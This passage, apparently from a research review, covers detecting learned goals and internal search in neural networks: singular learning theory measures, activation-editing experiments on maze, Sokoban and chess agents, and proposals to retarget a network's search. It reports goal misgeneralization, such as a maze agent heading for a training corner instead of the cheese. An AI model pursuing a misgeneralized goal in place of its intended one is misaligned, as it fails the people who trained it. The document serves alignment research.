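*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) uses this comparison for pairs of programs that fit the data equally well. If corner-seeking has a coefficient lower by 2 than cheese-seeking and there are 10,000 examples, the odds are 10,000², or 100 million to 1, in favor of corner-seeking. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives the same rate up to logarithmic factors, and notes that the prior enters only through the ratio of its densities at the two solutions, which is a constant. If the prior were a thousand times denser at the cheese-seeking solution, the odds would still be 100,000 to 1 in favor of corner-seeking.

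This quantifies the worry that training favors simple goals. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) points out that the favored region, the one with the lowest free energy, does not always have the lowest error on new data. For goals that differ only by a relabeling, such as cheese and clock, Δλ is zero, so the formula does not predict which one training will favor.

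The formula also leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n. Murfet and Troiani expect some of these to matter for programs, and call the emphasis on λ a starting point. One omitted term is a constant, which can be large when there are many weights. In a network with 1,000 weights, a difference of 0.02 per weight adds up to 20, which changes the odds by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. That is enough to reverse the odds of 100 million to 1.

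Large gaps in λ require even more caution. The coefficients of 40 and 55 in the earlier invented example would imply odds of 10⁶⁰ to 1 at the same sample size. If even one training run in a hundred produced a cheese-seeking mouse, we would have to conclude that the formula did not describe that training process.

### Two programs for one function

The best theoretical reason to expect more from the geometry is Murfet and Troiani's work on Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its program is a finite table that specifies, for each symbol and internal state, what to write, which state to enter and which way to move. Such tables are discrete, so they don't form a landscape on their own. Murfet and Troiani create one by imagining a universal machine that runs the program but sometimes misreads an entry of the table, with the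 probabilities of the possible misreadings as continuous parameters. The loss H is the squared probability of a wrong answer, averaged over inputs, and every correct program has H = 0.

Two programs that compute the same function can have quite different surroundings, because misreading an entry may ruin one program's answers and make no difference to the other's. Let gᵢ(x) count the ways in which a single misreading of type i spoils the answer on input x. Then the second derivatives of the loss at the program are

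½ ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over x of gᵢ(x) gⱼ(x)

The curvature reflects which parts of the program matter for the same inputs. If a program sorts its inputs into two kinds and handles each with separate instructions, no input's result depends on both sets of instructions, so the matrix of second derivatives has a block of zeros. Murfet and Troiani call this the geometric signature of control flow.

They work through a machine that accepts strings containing an A. It starts in a "reject" state, moves right past each B, and on finding an A switches to "accept" and stays there. They run it for two steps on the six strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. Misreading the entry that keeps it in "accept" makes the answer wrong on A, AB and AA. Misreading the entry that switches it to "accept" makes the answer wrong only on BA, because on a string that begins with A the machine is still on the A at the second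 step and can switch then. No string is sensitive to both errors, so the cross-term is zero, and the curvature for the first error is three times that for the second. The table can go wrong in 30 directions in all. For 24 of them a single misreading never changes an answer, and only four directions of the landscape are curved to second order.

Robustness of this kind lowers λ. If a program can correct any C misreadings among d possible types, its coefficient is at most d/(2(C + 1)) when only those d parameters vary. For the 24 harmless directions that gives a bound of 6, half of what 24 fully determined parameters would contribute. It would be a mistake, then, to assume that a search must have a higher coefficient than a table. A search that tolerates errors could have the lower one. (Murfet and Troiani warn that the bound covers only the parameters allowed to vary, and that errors in the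 correcting mechanism itself are a further problem.)

Their formula could be extended to the mouse by scoring single moves. In a pure look-up table, misreading one entry affects only that entry's square, so there are no cross-terms between squares. A search that rates every route with the same routine would have many cross-terms, since an error in the routine affects moves all over the board. Finding cross-terms might therefore rule out a plain table. But a rule such as "always go up and left" also uses the same few parameters everywhere, so cross-terms would be evidence of shared computation but not of search.

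Murfet and Troiani's general view, which they call structural Bayesianism, is that the posterior depends on how a program computes its answers as well as on what the answers are. They have shown this in examples, but they acknowledge that there is no general formal definition of a program's "internal structure" to test it against. Different programs can also give the same result in a given measurement. Two machines that both detect an A, for example, had the same geometry in the one direction they checked. The landscape also depends on the choice of universal machine and on how long the program runs. None of the programs in their examples has a goal beyond giving the right answer about a string.

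### Simplicity as code length

Another result links λ to a much older idea of simplicity. Ray Solomonoff's distribution M gives every binary string a probability by adding up all the programs whose output begins with that string, with a program of ℓ bits counting for 2^−ℓ. Strings with short explanations are therefore probable, and −log M measures how briefly a string can be described. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove that for data drawn from a suitable source

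−log M(data) ≤ nL + λ log n + smaller terms

where λ belongs to the simplest of the best-fitting solutions. Their proof builds a single program that runs on random bits. It uses some of the bits to choose a small cell of the space of weights, dividing the cell further as it goes, and others to generate data from the model at the cell's center. The probability that it produces a given dataset matches the total that Bayesian learning assigns to that dataset to within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2. Since this program is one of those in Solomonoff's sum, its probability sets a floor under M, which is the same as a ceiling on the description length.

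With 10,000 examples, each unit of λ adds about 13 bits to the ceiling. This makes it easier to believe that λ measures simplicity in a sense that doesn't depend on the details of neural networks. But the inequality gives only an upper bound. A quite different program might describe the same data far more briefly, so a high λ doesn't show that what the network learned is complicated. The constant among the smaller terms also includes the length of a description of the whole model.

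Code length, like λ, can fail to distinguish one goal from another, because "go to the cheese" and "go to the clock" can have equally short codes.

### What a susceptibility adds

A susceptibility measures how an observable, usually the loss with one component varied, responds to a particular change in the data. Computing it for many components and inputs gives a matrix with readable row and column labels. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Interpretability for Turing Machines* that, under suitable symmetry conditions, relabeling a machine's symbols and states moves the matrix's entries to the correspondingly relabeled places. This is the closest published counterpart to the cheese-and-clock argument. After relabeling, a component that used to respond to examples about cheese would respond to examples about clocks, but λ would be the same.

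Snikkers and colleagues also show that susceptibilities can reveal differences between algorithms that give the same answers. They studied 38,019 finite automata, which are Turing machines that only read and always move right. On a fixed set of test strings, all the machines agreed about which ones contain an A or a 0. In some machines, accepted and rejected strings pass through separate intermediate states, while in others they share states. The team proved that in separated machines certain blocks of the susceptibility matrix have rank at most 2, meaning that every row of a block is a weighted sum of the same two patterns. In their numerical estimates, only the separated machines had such blocks. They also give a small example in which susceptibilities detect a kind of error that does not show up in the second derivatives.

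This is better evidence for the program than any result about λ, because nobody could have distinguished these machines by their answers on the test strings. Knowing which property to look for helped the team, as did being able to verify it in each machine's table, but nobody has such a table for a trained network.

When can a susceptibility reveal a goal? The two-weight mouse is simple enough for an exact calculation, which is again not from a published source. Keep the posterior near the trained weights with a penalty of γ/2 times the squared distance from them, as the sampling methods do. Mix in a few examples with the cheese on the right and the clock on the left, and count "go right" as correct. The loss on these examples is (u − v − 1)². As the observable, take u, the weight on the cheese. The formula χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL) then gives

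- χ = 0 for the cheese-seeking mouse at (1, 0)
- χ = 4/γ for the clock-seeking mouse at (0, 1)

The clock-seeking mouse gets the new examples wrong, so the altered data would pull its cheese weight upward. The cheese-seeking mouse already gets them right, so the data would not pull its cheese weight in either direction.

The difference disappears if we add more examples with both objects on the same side, since χ is then zero for both mice. Elliott and Murfet show that the susceptibility to any mixture of data is the weighted average of the susceptibilities to the single examples, so combining a greater variety of examples that don't separate the goals won't separate them either. They also note that when a model can represent the true distribution exactly, all the best solutions have the same loss on each training example. The data shift therefore has to include situations in which the candidate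 goals lead to different actions.

The choice of observable also matters. Suppose we keep the examples that separate cheese from clock but track the total loss L instead of u. L depends only on the sum u + v, and χ is the same for both mice. χ is also the same for both if we track the loss with only u varied, which is the usual kind of component observable. Elliott and Murfet explain that such cases arise because, in a bowl-shaped landscape that is exactly quadratic, the learning coefficient does not respond to changes in the data at leading order, and loss-based susceptibilities get their information from cubic and higher terms. Real networks have such terms, so these susceptibilities might separate the two mice there. But this is not guaranteed, and a null result would not show that two networks have the same goal.

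A more practical objection is that anyone who has examples with the cheese and the clock apart can put the mouse in those situations and watch where it goes. This behavioral test is more direct and takes less work. A susceptibility could add to it by showing which components of the network respond when the two objects are separated.

### How this compares with the formal definitions

MacDermott and colleagues' measure requires a list of candidate goals and behavior from situations where those goals would lead to different actions. A susceptibility can use the same two inputs, but researchers still have to think of the candidate goals and collect the behavior.

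The causal definition of Kenton and colleagues is a closer match, because it depends on how a policy would change if actions had different consequences. The observable could be the probability that the mouse goes right in some situation, and the data shift could be a change in how the world works. The susceptibility would then be the rate at which a Bayesian learner's policy adapts. But a susceptibility describes only small changes. Their adaptive mouse on ice keeps choosing right until the probability that the cheese is there falls below one half, so at the original 0.9 its rate of change is exactly zero, and a first-order measurement would miss the adaptation that makes the mouse an agent.

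The result on automata gives some hope of recognizing the search that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires, since the use of intermediate states is a fact about how a computation proceeds. But a low-rank block indicates only that a group of components responds to a group of inputs in a simple way. Showing that one component's output determines another's choice during a single run takes an intervention.

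### How far the theory reaches

These arguments mostly accept the theory's claims, but the essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* questions whether its central approximation applies to real networks. The essay accepts that the theorems hold for a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit. But the amount of data needed to guarantee the approximation could be exponential in some power of the number of weights, which is very large in real networks. The essay also objects that almost any small imperfection in a model or its data removes exact singularities.

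The mouse illustrates the objection about fragility. Suppose that in one training example out of 10,000 the cheese and the clock are on opposite sides, with the cheese as the correct choice. The loss becomes 0.9999(u + v − 1)² + 0.0001(u − v − 1)². Strictly speaking, the valley is gone, and the loss has a single lowest point at (1, 0), with λ = 1. But moving from there to the clock-seeking mouse raises the loss by only 0.0004. With far fewer than 2,500 examples, the posterior therefore still spreads along the old valley, and a measurement of λ gives roughly 1/2 because the learner has too little data for the exact value to apply.

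The essay argues that the theory's predictions fail in two cases. The first is a network that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Another approximation, taken from physics and supported by experiments, gives this network a free energy that no single singularity determines. Its leading term depends on how the weights of many neurons are distributed and is not a rational number, whereas λ always is. The second case is the approximation of a large matrix by a product of smaller ones. Matrices in trained networks often have many small singular values (numbers that measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions) that decrease gradually. The singular approximation treats these small values as exactly zero, which gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. The essay only sketches this calculation.

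The essay exempts some work done under the theory's name from this criticism. It praises the measurements of Baker and colleagues, which it says rest on general links between statistical physics and learning rather than on singularities. Elliott and Murfet's primer supports this reading. The empirical form of the covariance formula, which gives the response to reweighting individual examples, is exact for any posterior and does not need large amounts of data.

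The objections therefore weaken the posterior odds n^Δλ most, because those odds rely on the limit. Even given these objections, λ does not identify goals. In the cheese-and-clock argument, the volumes are equal at every tolerance, so estimates at any practical scale would be equal too. Adding unrelated parameters also raises a finite-scale estimate, by about 1/2 for each sharply determined parameter.

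The odds also describe exact Bayesian learning, which takes too much computation to use on large networks. Those networks are trained by gradient descent instead. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) suggests that an "as-yet-unknown principle" leads gradient training to trade loss against complexity in a similar way. Researchers might develop a better theory by starting with a sampling algorithm that approaches the posterior over time and looking for a geometric quantity that governs how long this takes.

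The focus on phase transitions may also be too narrow. A goal could form gradually, and safety depends on how the network generalizes, whether or not training passed through a sharp change. The theory doesn't yet explain what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models in how they generalize. This matters for goals because the architecture helps determine which goal is simple. In a fully connected network with cheese and clock inputs of the same form, neither goal has an advantage. If the designers give the cheese input its own pathway with more layers, the symmetry is gone, and finding which goal has the lower λ requires a calculation for that particular network.

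## Intervention experiments on game-playing networks

Researchers can also test which goal a network has by overwriting some of its activations (the numbers it computes from a given input) while it runs and checking whether the agent's behavior changes as predicted. If certain activations hold the mouse's target, writing another position into them should send the mouse there. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimizer requires this kind of evidence. Researchers can also use the results to check the geometric measurements, since a susceptibility that is supposed to reveal a goal should at least agree with what happens when they edit that goal.

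These experiments can reveal four kinds of structure in a network. A represented target is an internal record of the place or state the agent heads for. A plan is a record of moves it has yet to make. An evaluation step rates possible moves or plans, and a full search loop proposes candidates, rates them and acts on the ratings. An agent can have a target without a plan, or a plan it never compared with any other.

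### Cheese channels in a maze network

Langosco and colleagues trained a real counterpart of the mouse, a network of 3.5 million weights, to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the trained network sometimes goes to it and sometimes walks past it toward the top-right corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first looked for what determines whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the two forked, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using only three distances in the maze predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the team controlled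 for the number of steps. An agent that cared only about the length of its walk would have no reason to respond to straight-line distance, because walls can make the route to nearby cheese long. Mini and colleagues conclude that the sight of nearby cheese triggers the pursuit, and that the network has several goals that depend on context. A method that identified either the corner or the cheese as this network's only goal would therefore be wrong.

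They then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly lines up with the maze. By inspecting them, the team found 11 channels with positive activations where the cheese was. To test whether the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. The difference supports the hypothesis that the network uses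 these channels to locate the cheese, but the changes in the matched cases show that the channels also carry other information.

In the best-known result, the team changed just one of 32,768 activations, setting an entry in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this control as the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are per-step figures, so a mouse that takes each correct step with probability 0.647 completes a ten-step path without deviating about 1.3% of the time, though it may still arrive by a detour. Control weakened for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the actual cheese steered the mouse better than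 any of the edits, so the network must have other cheese-seeking circuits that the team did not find.

Mini and colleagues also steered the network with whole patterns of activations. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference between the two while the mouse was choosing its moves. The mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese and often behaved as if it were not there. Adding the difference had no effect. With a similar pattern for the corner, adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Mini and colleagues could not explain this asymmetry.

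This intervention found a represented target. After the edit, the mouse walks to an empty square, so the later layers use whatever position the channels hold as a destination. The channels therefore do more than register where the cheese is, which any network that steers by the cheese has to do. Their role in the network is much closer to a goal than a complexity estimate is. The experiments did not show how the network gets from a position to a route. They also did not find channels of this kind for the corner. There may not be any, because a preference for a fixed place can be built into the weights without a variable that records it.

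### Plans in a box-pushing network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a walled grid until every box is on a target square. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays the game well. It has a memory and runs several rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move. Its training is "model-free", meaning that it learns without being given a model of the game or a planning algorithm. The network solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before the first move. This suggests planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might also benefit from more time.

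The first study of the network's internals, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), gave the planning hypothesis some support. It found activations that predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and influence them. It also found that the agent walks in circles at the start of some levels, which gives it more time to compute before it commits to a push, and that training rewards this habit.

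Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent with no explicit world model counts as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They trained probes on the activations at each square to predict either the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square or the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. The smallest probes had only 160 parameters (32 activations times five outputs), so they had little capacity to compute the answer themselves, but they did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions for all the squares look like a plan, with connected routes from boxes to targets.

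To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When the routes were for the agent itself, it took the long one and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited, compared with about 30% for random patterns of similar size. Redirecting a box was harder. The edit succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases in the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random patterns. Part of the effect may come from blocking the short route. But in the examples they show, the decoded plan also moves to the long route, so the edit seems to change the plan itself.

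Evidence for the evaluation step is weaker. In some levels, the decoded plan begins with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then changes to a longer one that works. In others, the agent reassigns boxes to different targets. Plans also become more accurate when the team makes the agent wait five steps, which gives it 15 more ticks. An agent that evaluates its plans would behave this way, but Bush and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative, and it does not identify what does the evaluating.

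They also examined saved copies of the network from the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with better-formed plans gained more from extra thinking time, and the gain became reliable only once the plans were sufficiently developed. This is useful for developmental interpretability because it gives a way to date the start of planning without using geometry. Learning coefficients could then be measured on the same copies to check whether the coefficients changed at that point.

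#### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went from reading plans to explaining how a network of the same type makes them. They found that individual channels hold the plan, so they did not need probes to read it. For example, high activation at a square in a "box-right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Erasing the memory in those 59 lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

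The next step was to read the weights that connect these channels. The planning process they describe runs roughly as follows:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets in the image and start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other weights extend each piece by one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favor straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
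3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same extending weights carry these back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher activation wins.

The team tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally the network quickly settles on one route, but when they removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards maintain the longer paths needed to solve a 40-by-40 level. The team also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

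Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They compare the path activations to a value function, which rates how good each action is in each situation. Targets add positive values, obstacles add negative ones, and competition between directions selects among them. Of these experiments on games, this one comes closest to a full search loop, and we can see in the weights how the selection depends on the ratings.

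The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a value function should give longer routes lower values, but the path activations do not record length. The agent tends to choose short routes because paths grow at a limited speed and a short one usually connects first. The team exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. So the network's objective, as far as it has one, differs slightly from the reward. A detector that looked for a stored objective would miss the preference for short routes, because it is a by-product of timing. Whether the rest of the objective counts as "explicitly represented" depends on how strictly we read Hubinger and colleagues, because much of it lies in the weights that start paths at targets.

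The team also could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they call their work a partial reverse-engineering. But their method exposed a weakness in earlier ones. Editing the path channels for boxes produced the intended action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits along a probe's direction. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes gave some weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, so a probe can be accurate even if it doesn't isolate the channels that drive the behavior.

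### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. In normal use, a program outside the network searches through possible continuations. Researchers have studied its policy network, which can choose a move in a single pass without that search, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network. The policy network is a transformer with 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit, much as a language model treats words.

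Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a smaller version does not. Each has one best line of play, consisting of the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they call the third. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly in a way that greatly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the smaller version's. Then they ran the network on the original board and swapped in activations from the altered board, one square at a time.

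In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land was unusually important. Swapping its activations in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Swapping those of the most sensitive unrelated square reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average. One attention head carries information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights (numbers that set how much information flows from one square to another), and setting the one for this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

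These results suggest that the network plans, or at least that a future move influences its choice of the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. They also chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so we cannot infer how often the network uses it in ordinary positions.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether a chess network compares alternative lines of play. The study used 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two good first moves, each with its own follow-up. Disrupting the network's activations at the square of one line's third move often made it more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if it weighs the consequences of both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh. Which head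 matters most depends on whether the line ends in checkmate. This specialization fits a set of learned patterns about as well as it fits a general search procedure, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

#### When the network finds the move and plays another

The most important follow-up for inferring goals from mechanisms is *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025). They worked out which move the network would play if its computation stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", nearly half of which end in checkmate.

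Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these positions and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects, which suggests that the network's mistakes are not due to a failure of look-ahead. The correct solution involved sacrificing a piece in 87.3% of cases, but the network mostly played a quiet move instead. They therefore suspected that the last layers favor safe play. To test this, they found the direction in the activations that made the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations in the opposite direction just before the final layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

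On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had got right before, so the edit must do more than uncover answers that the last layers had overridden. Still, a tendency toward safe play is the best explanation for most of the cases.

The training objective does not seem to cause these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates the network's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Safe play is presumably a good policy in most of the games the network learned from, and it carries over to rare positions where it is a mistake. This resembles goal misgeneralization on a small scale. Someone who understood only the look-ahead mechanism, however thoroughly, would have predicted the wrong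 move in thousands of positions.

### Retargeting the search

If a network contains a search process, we might be able to change what it searches for. John Wentworth proposed this as a way to align AI systems in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Researchers would find the network's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions, then find its search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. The proposal assumes that the network has a suitable concept and a search process that can take different targets. *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth's follow-up, explains what such a process might be and why training might produce one.

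Retargeting the search is attractive because researchers could set the goal directly instead of hoping that training instilled the right one. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. They would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, so that a misaligned system does not develop first. That would require knowing when a search begins to form, which researchers in developmental interpretability hope to detect.

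The main objection is that a network may have no separate search to find. A commenter on the essay argued that search takes more computation than heuristics (learned rules of thumb), and that training favors efficiency. A network that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't rate 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but then most of the intelligence lies in generating those plans. Changing how the network makes the final choice would leave the part that generates plans aimed at the old goal.

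Wentworth replied that search need not be brute force. The A* algorithm finds routes efficiently by adding the distance traveled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining. In a maze, the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, can serve as this estimate for any destination. If a network's heuristics are like this, they depend on the environment but not on the goal, so they still work when the target changes. The commenter answered that a network that only ever pursues one goal would likely learn shortcuts specific to that goal.

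Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. If we wanted it to maximize the number of pawns it ever has, we could keep the part that searches through sequences of moves, but its methods for judging whether a position is winning and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth thinks that capable systems will be more flexible than this, since people switch to new tasks all the time, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. The first commenter eventually agreed that a network's architecture could allow retargeting, but still expected search to play a minor role in practice.

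Part of the disagreement comes from the lack of a clear definition of search, which *Searching for Search* also points out. The target raises a similar difficulty. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that a network may have concepts that correspond to what we care about, but that these could be very fuzzy.

The experiments on games were less favorable to retargeting than a simple choice between search and heuristics would suggest. The maze network can be partly retargeted by changing one number, although nobody has found a search in it, so success at redirecting an agent does not show that it searches. The Sokoban network appears to search, which counts against the strongest form of the heuristics objection. But its search consists of weights that encode how boxes move and that start paths at target squares. We could probably make it plan for targets in the wrong places, but there is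 no obvious place to write in a different kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes apart.

Look-ahead is only one influence on the chess network's move. Even if we managed to aim it at something other than winning, the last layers would still favor safe play, and they already override the look-ahead in thousands of puzzles.

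## Susceptibilities in a gridworld agent

A learning coefficient for the whole network can rise when the mouse learns something more complex, but it does not show which layers changed or in which situations the change helps. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* examines both in agents that steer a mouse to cheese in a gridworld, the setting in which Elliott and colleagues had already estimated learning coefficients. The mouse goes through three developmental phases. It first steps up or left at random, then heads for the top-left corner (passing through the cheese if it can), and finally walks straight to the cheese wherever it is. Because the experimenters know when the mouse's apparent goal changes during training, this is the closest test so far of whether the tools of singular learning theory can recognize a goal.

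### Shifting the starting states

For a language model, the shift in the data is a little more of some kind of text. For the mouse, it is a change in where episodes begin. A starting state is one placement of the mouse and the cheese on the 11-by-11 board, so there are 121 × 120 = 14,520 of them. In the main runs, the cheese is in the corner in 40% of episodes and at a random square in the rest. If Λ is this distribution, the shift makes one starting state s slightly more common:

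Λₕ = (1 − h)Λ + h · (always start from s)

The observable is the rise in regret when only one component's weights vary. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of that observable with G_s − G, where G_s is the regret in episodes that start from s and G is the regret over all training episodes.

Elliott and colleagues divide the network's 197,444 weights into six components. Three convolutional blocks process the image of the board, two fully connected layers combine the results, and a small policy layer turns them into scores for the four moves. Each starting state therefore gets a vector of six numbers, one per component. A positive number means that starting from s more often would make the component effectively more complex, and a negative number means that it would make it simpler. ("Effectively" matters here. The exact coefficient is a fixed rational number that small shifts generally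 leave alone, so the susceptibility tracks its finite-sample counterpart.)

The board was so small that the team could compute regret exactly, so the only noise came from sampling the weights. The sampling still took about 9,000 GPU hours, three times as much as training all the agents.

If we weight each state by how often it occurs in training, the regrets G_s average to G, so the formula makes the susceptibilities average to zero. They therefore measure states only relative to one another, and if one group of states lies below zero, another must lie above it.

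### From a blind policy to two clusters

In phase 1 the mouse ignores what it sees. The refined learning coefficients are largest in the last two layers, and the convolutional blocks account for only 1.2% of the variance in the susceptibilities. We would expect this of a "blind" policy, since changing how the network processes the image makes little difference if later layers don't use the result.

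However, the susceptibilities already separate the states into groups. They are larger when the mouse starts below the cheese, to its right, or both. These are the only states from which a mouse that goes up and left can reach the cheese, and I will call them the easy states. Elliott and colleagues take the separation as a sign of latent geometric "understanding", which seems too generous, because G_s can vary with the weights only where the mouse has some chance of a reward. A policy with no access to the board would therefore produce much the same separation.

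As phase 2 begins, the coefficients of the convolutional blocks rise sharply and overtake those of the later layers. The mouse now has to see the cheese to avoid going past its row or column. The typical size of the susceptibilities grows about tenfold. A single pattern across the components, mostly in the convolutional blocks, explains around 90% of the variation in the susceptibilities, and the easy states still dominate.

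At the start of phase 3, the states from which the corner-seeking mouse had earned nothing form a second cluster with large positive susceptibilities, while the easy states stay near or below zero. The mouse now finds the cheese about equally well from both groups, so the split doesn't show up in its success rate. Over the rest of training, the clusters move closer together and the susceptibilities shrink by a factor of about seven in the average run, while the policy hardly changes.

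### A simple subroutine and a complex one

Elliott and colleagues suggest that the clusters reflect a kind of branching. A program might send one class of inputs to one subroutine and the rest to another. Both subroutines may give perfect answers, but the first may need fewer finely tuned weights. More inputs of the first class would then make the geometry of that simpler subroutine matter more, and the susceptibilities would differ between the classes. A neural network doesn't branch this cleanly, but some of its weights may matter much more for some inputs than for others.

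The corner-seeking rule already gives shortest paths from the easy states, so training could leave it in place there and build something more complicated for the other states. On this hypothesis, the mouse at the start of phase 3 runs a mixture of two algorithms, the earlier corner-seeking rule and the more complicated one. The clusters would then merge as one uniform method gradually replaces both.

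Something similar happens when training favors no corner or direction. The team trained 101 agents with the cheese placed uniformly at random. Directions give the mouse's position relative to the cheese, so a mouse on the right has to walk left. The team called a direction "distinguished" if nearly all its susceptibilities in the second fully connected layer were lower than nearly all of those for diagonal placements. Early in phase 3, 80 of the 101 agents had one or two distinguished directions, spread fairly evenly over the four possibilities. The initial weights seem to determine which directions become distinguished, since the same direction became distinguished again when the team retrained agents from the same initial weights with different random episodes.

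### Removing the streaks

The hypothesis needed tests that did not rely on reading scatter plots. One test began with two thin "streaks" of states in phase 1, which stood apart from the other states where the blind mouse earns nothing. In the streak states, the mouse is on the left edge with the cheese just to the right of the corner, or on the top edge with the cheese just below the corner. Their susceptibility vectors were on average about four times as long as those of the other unrewarded states.

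If unrewarded states influence the network at this point mainly through the streaks, removing them should make phase 3 harder to reach. Elliott and colleagues trained 100 agents without these states and another 100 without the mirror-image states at the opposite corner.

| Training states | Runs in phase 3 by step 5,000 | Runs in phase 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror-image states removed (control) | 37.0% | 89.0% |
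| Streak states removed | 18.0% | 67.0% |

This is a large effect for so few states, only about 20 of the 14,520 by the description. The susceptibilities of a blind policy identified situations that affect whether the agent ever learns to seek the cheese, which is close to what researchers in developmental interpretability hoped for.

The result is weaker evidence about subroutines, because a simpler explanation is possible. Starting from a streak state, a mouse that only moves up or left ends up in the corner, next to the cheese. One stray step then earns a reward, which gives the network an easy first chance to learn that going to the corner isn't always best. In the control states, the cheese is near the opposite corner, where this mouse has no reason to go, so the network doesn't get that chance. The control rules out the possibility that removing any 20 states would do the same damage,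 but not this simpler explanation.

### Biased training and activation steering

The team also tried to create a distinguished direction on purpose. They replaced some episodes of uniform training with ones in which the mouse started directly to the right of the cheese. "Right" became the only distinguished direction in 60 of 100 runs when these made up an extra 20% of episodes, and in 77 of 100 when they made up an extra 30%. Under uniform training, this happened in about 15% of runs. The team measured all these susceptibilities with uniform starting states, so the bias was in the trained networks, not the sampling.

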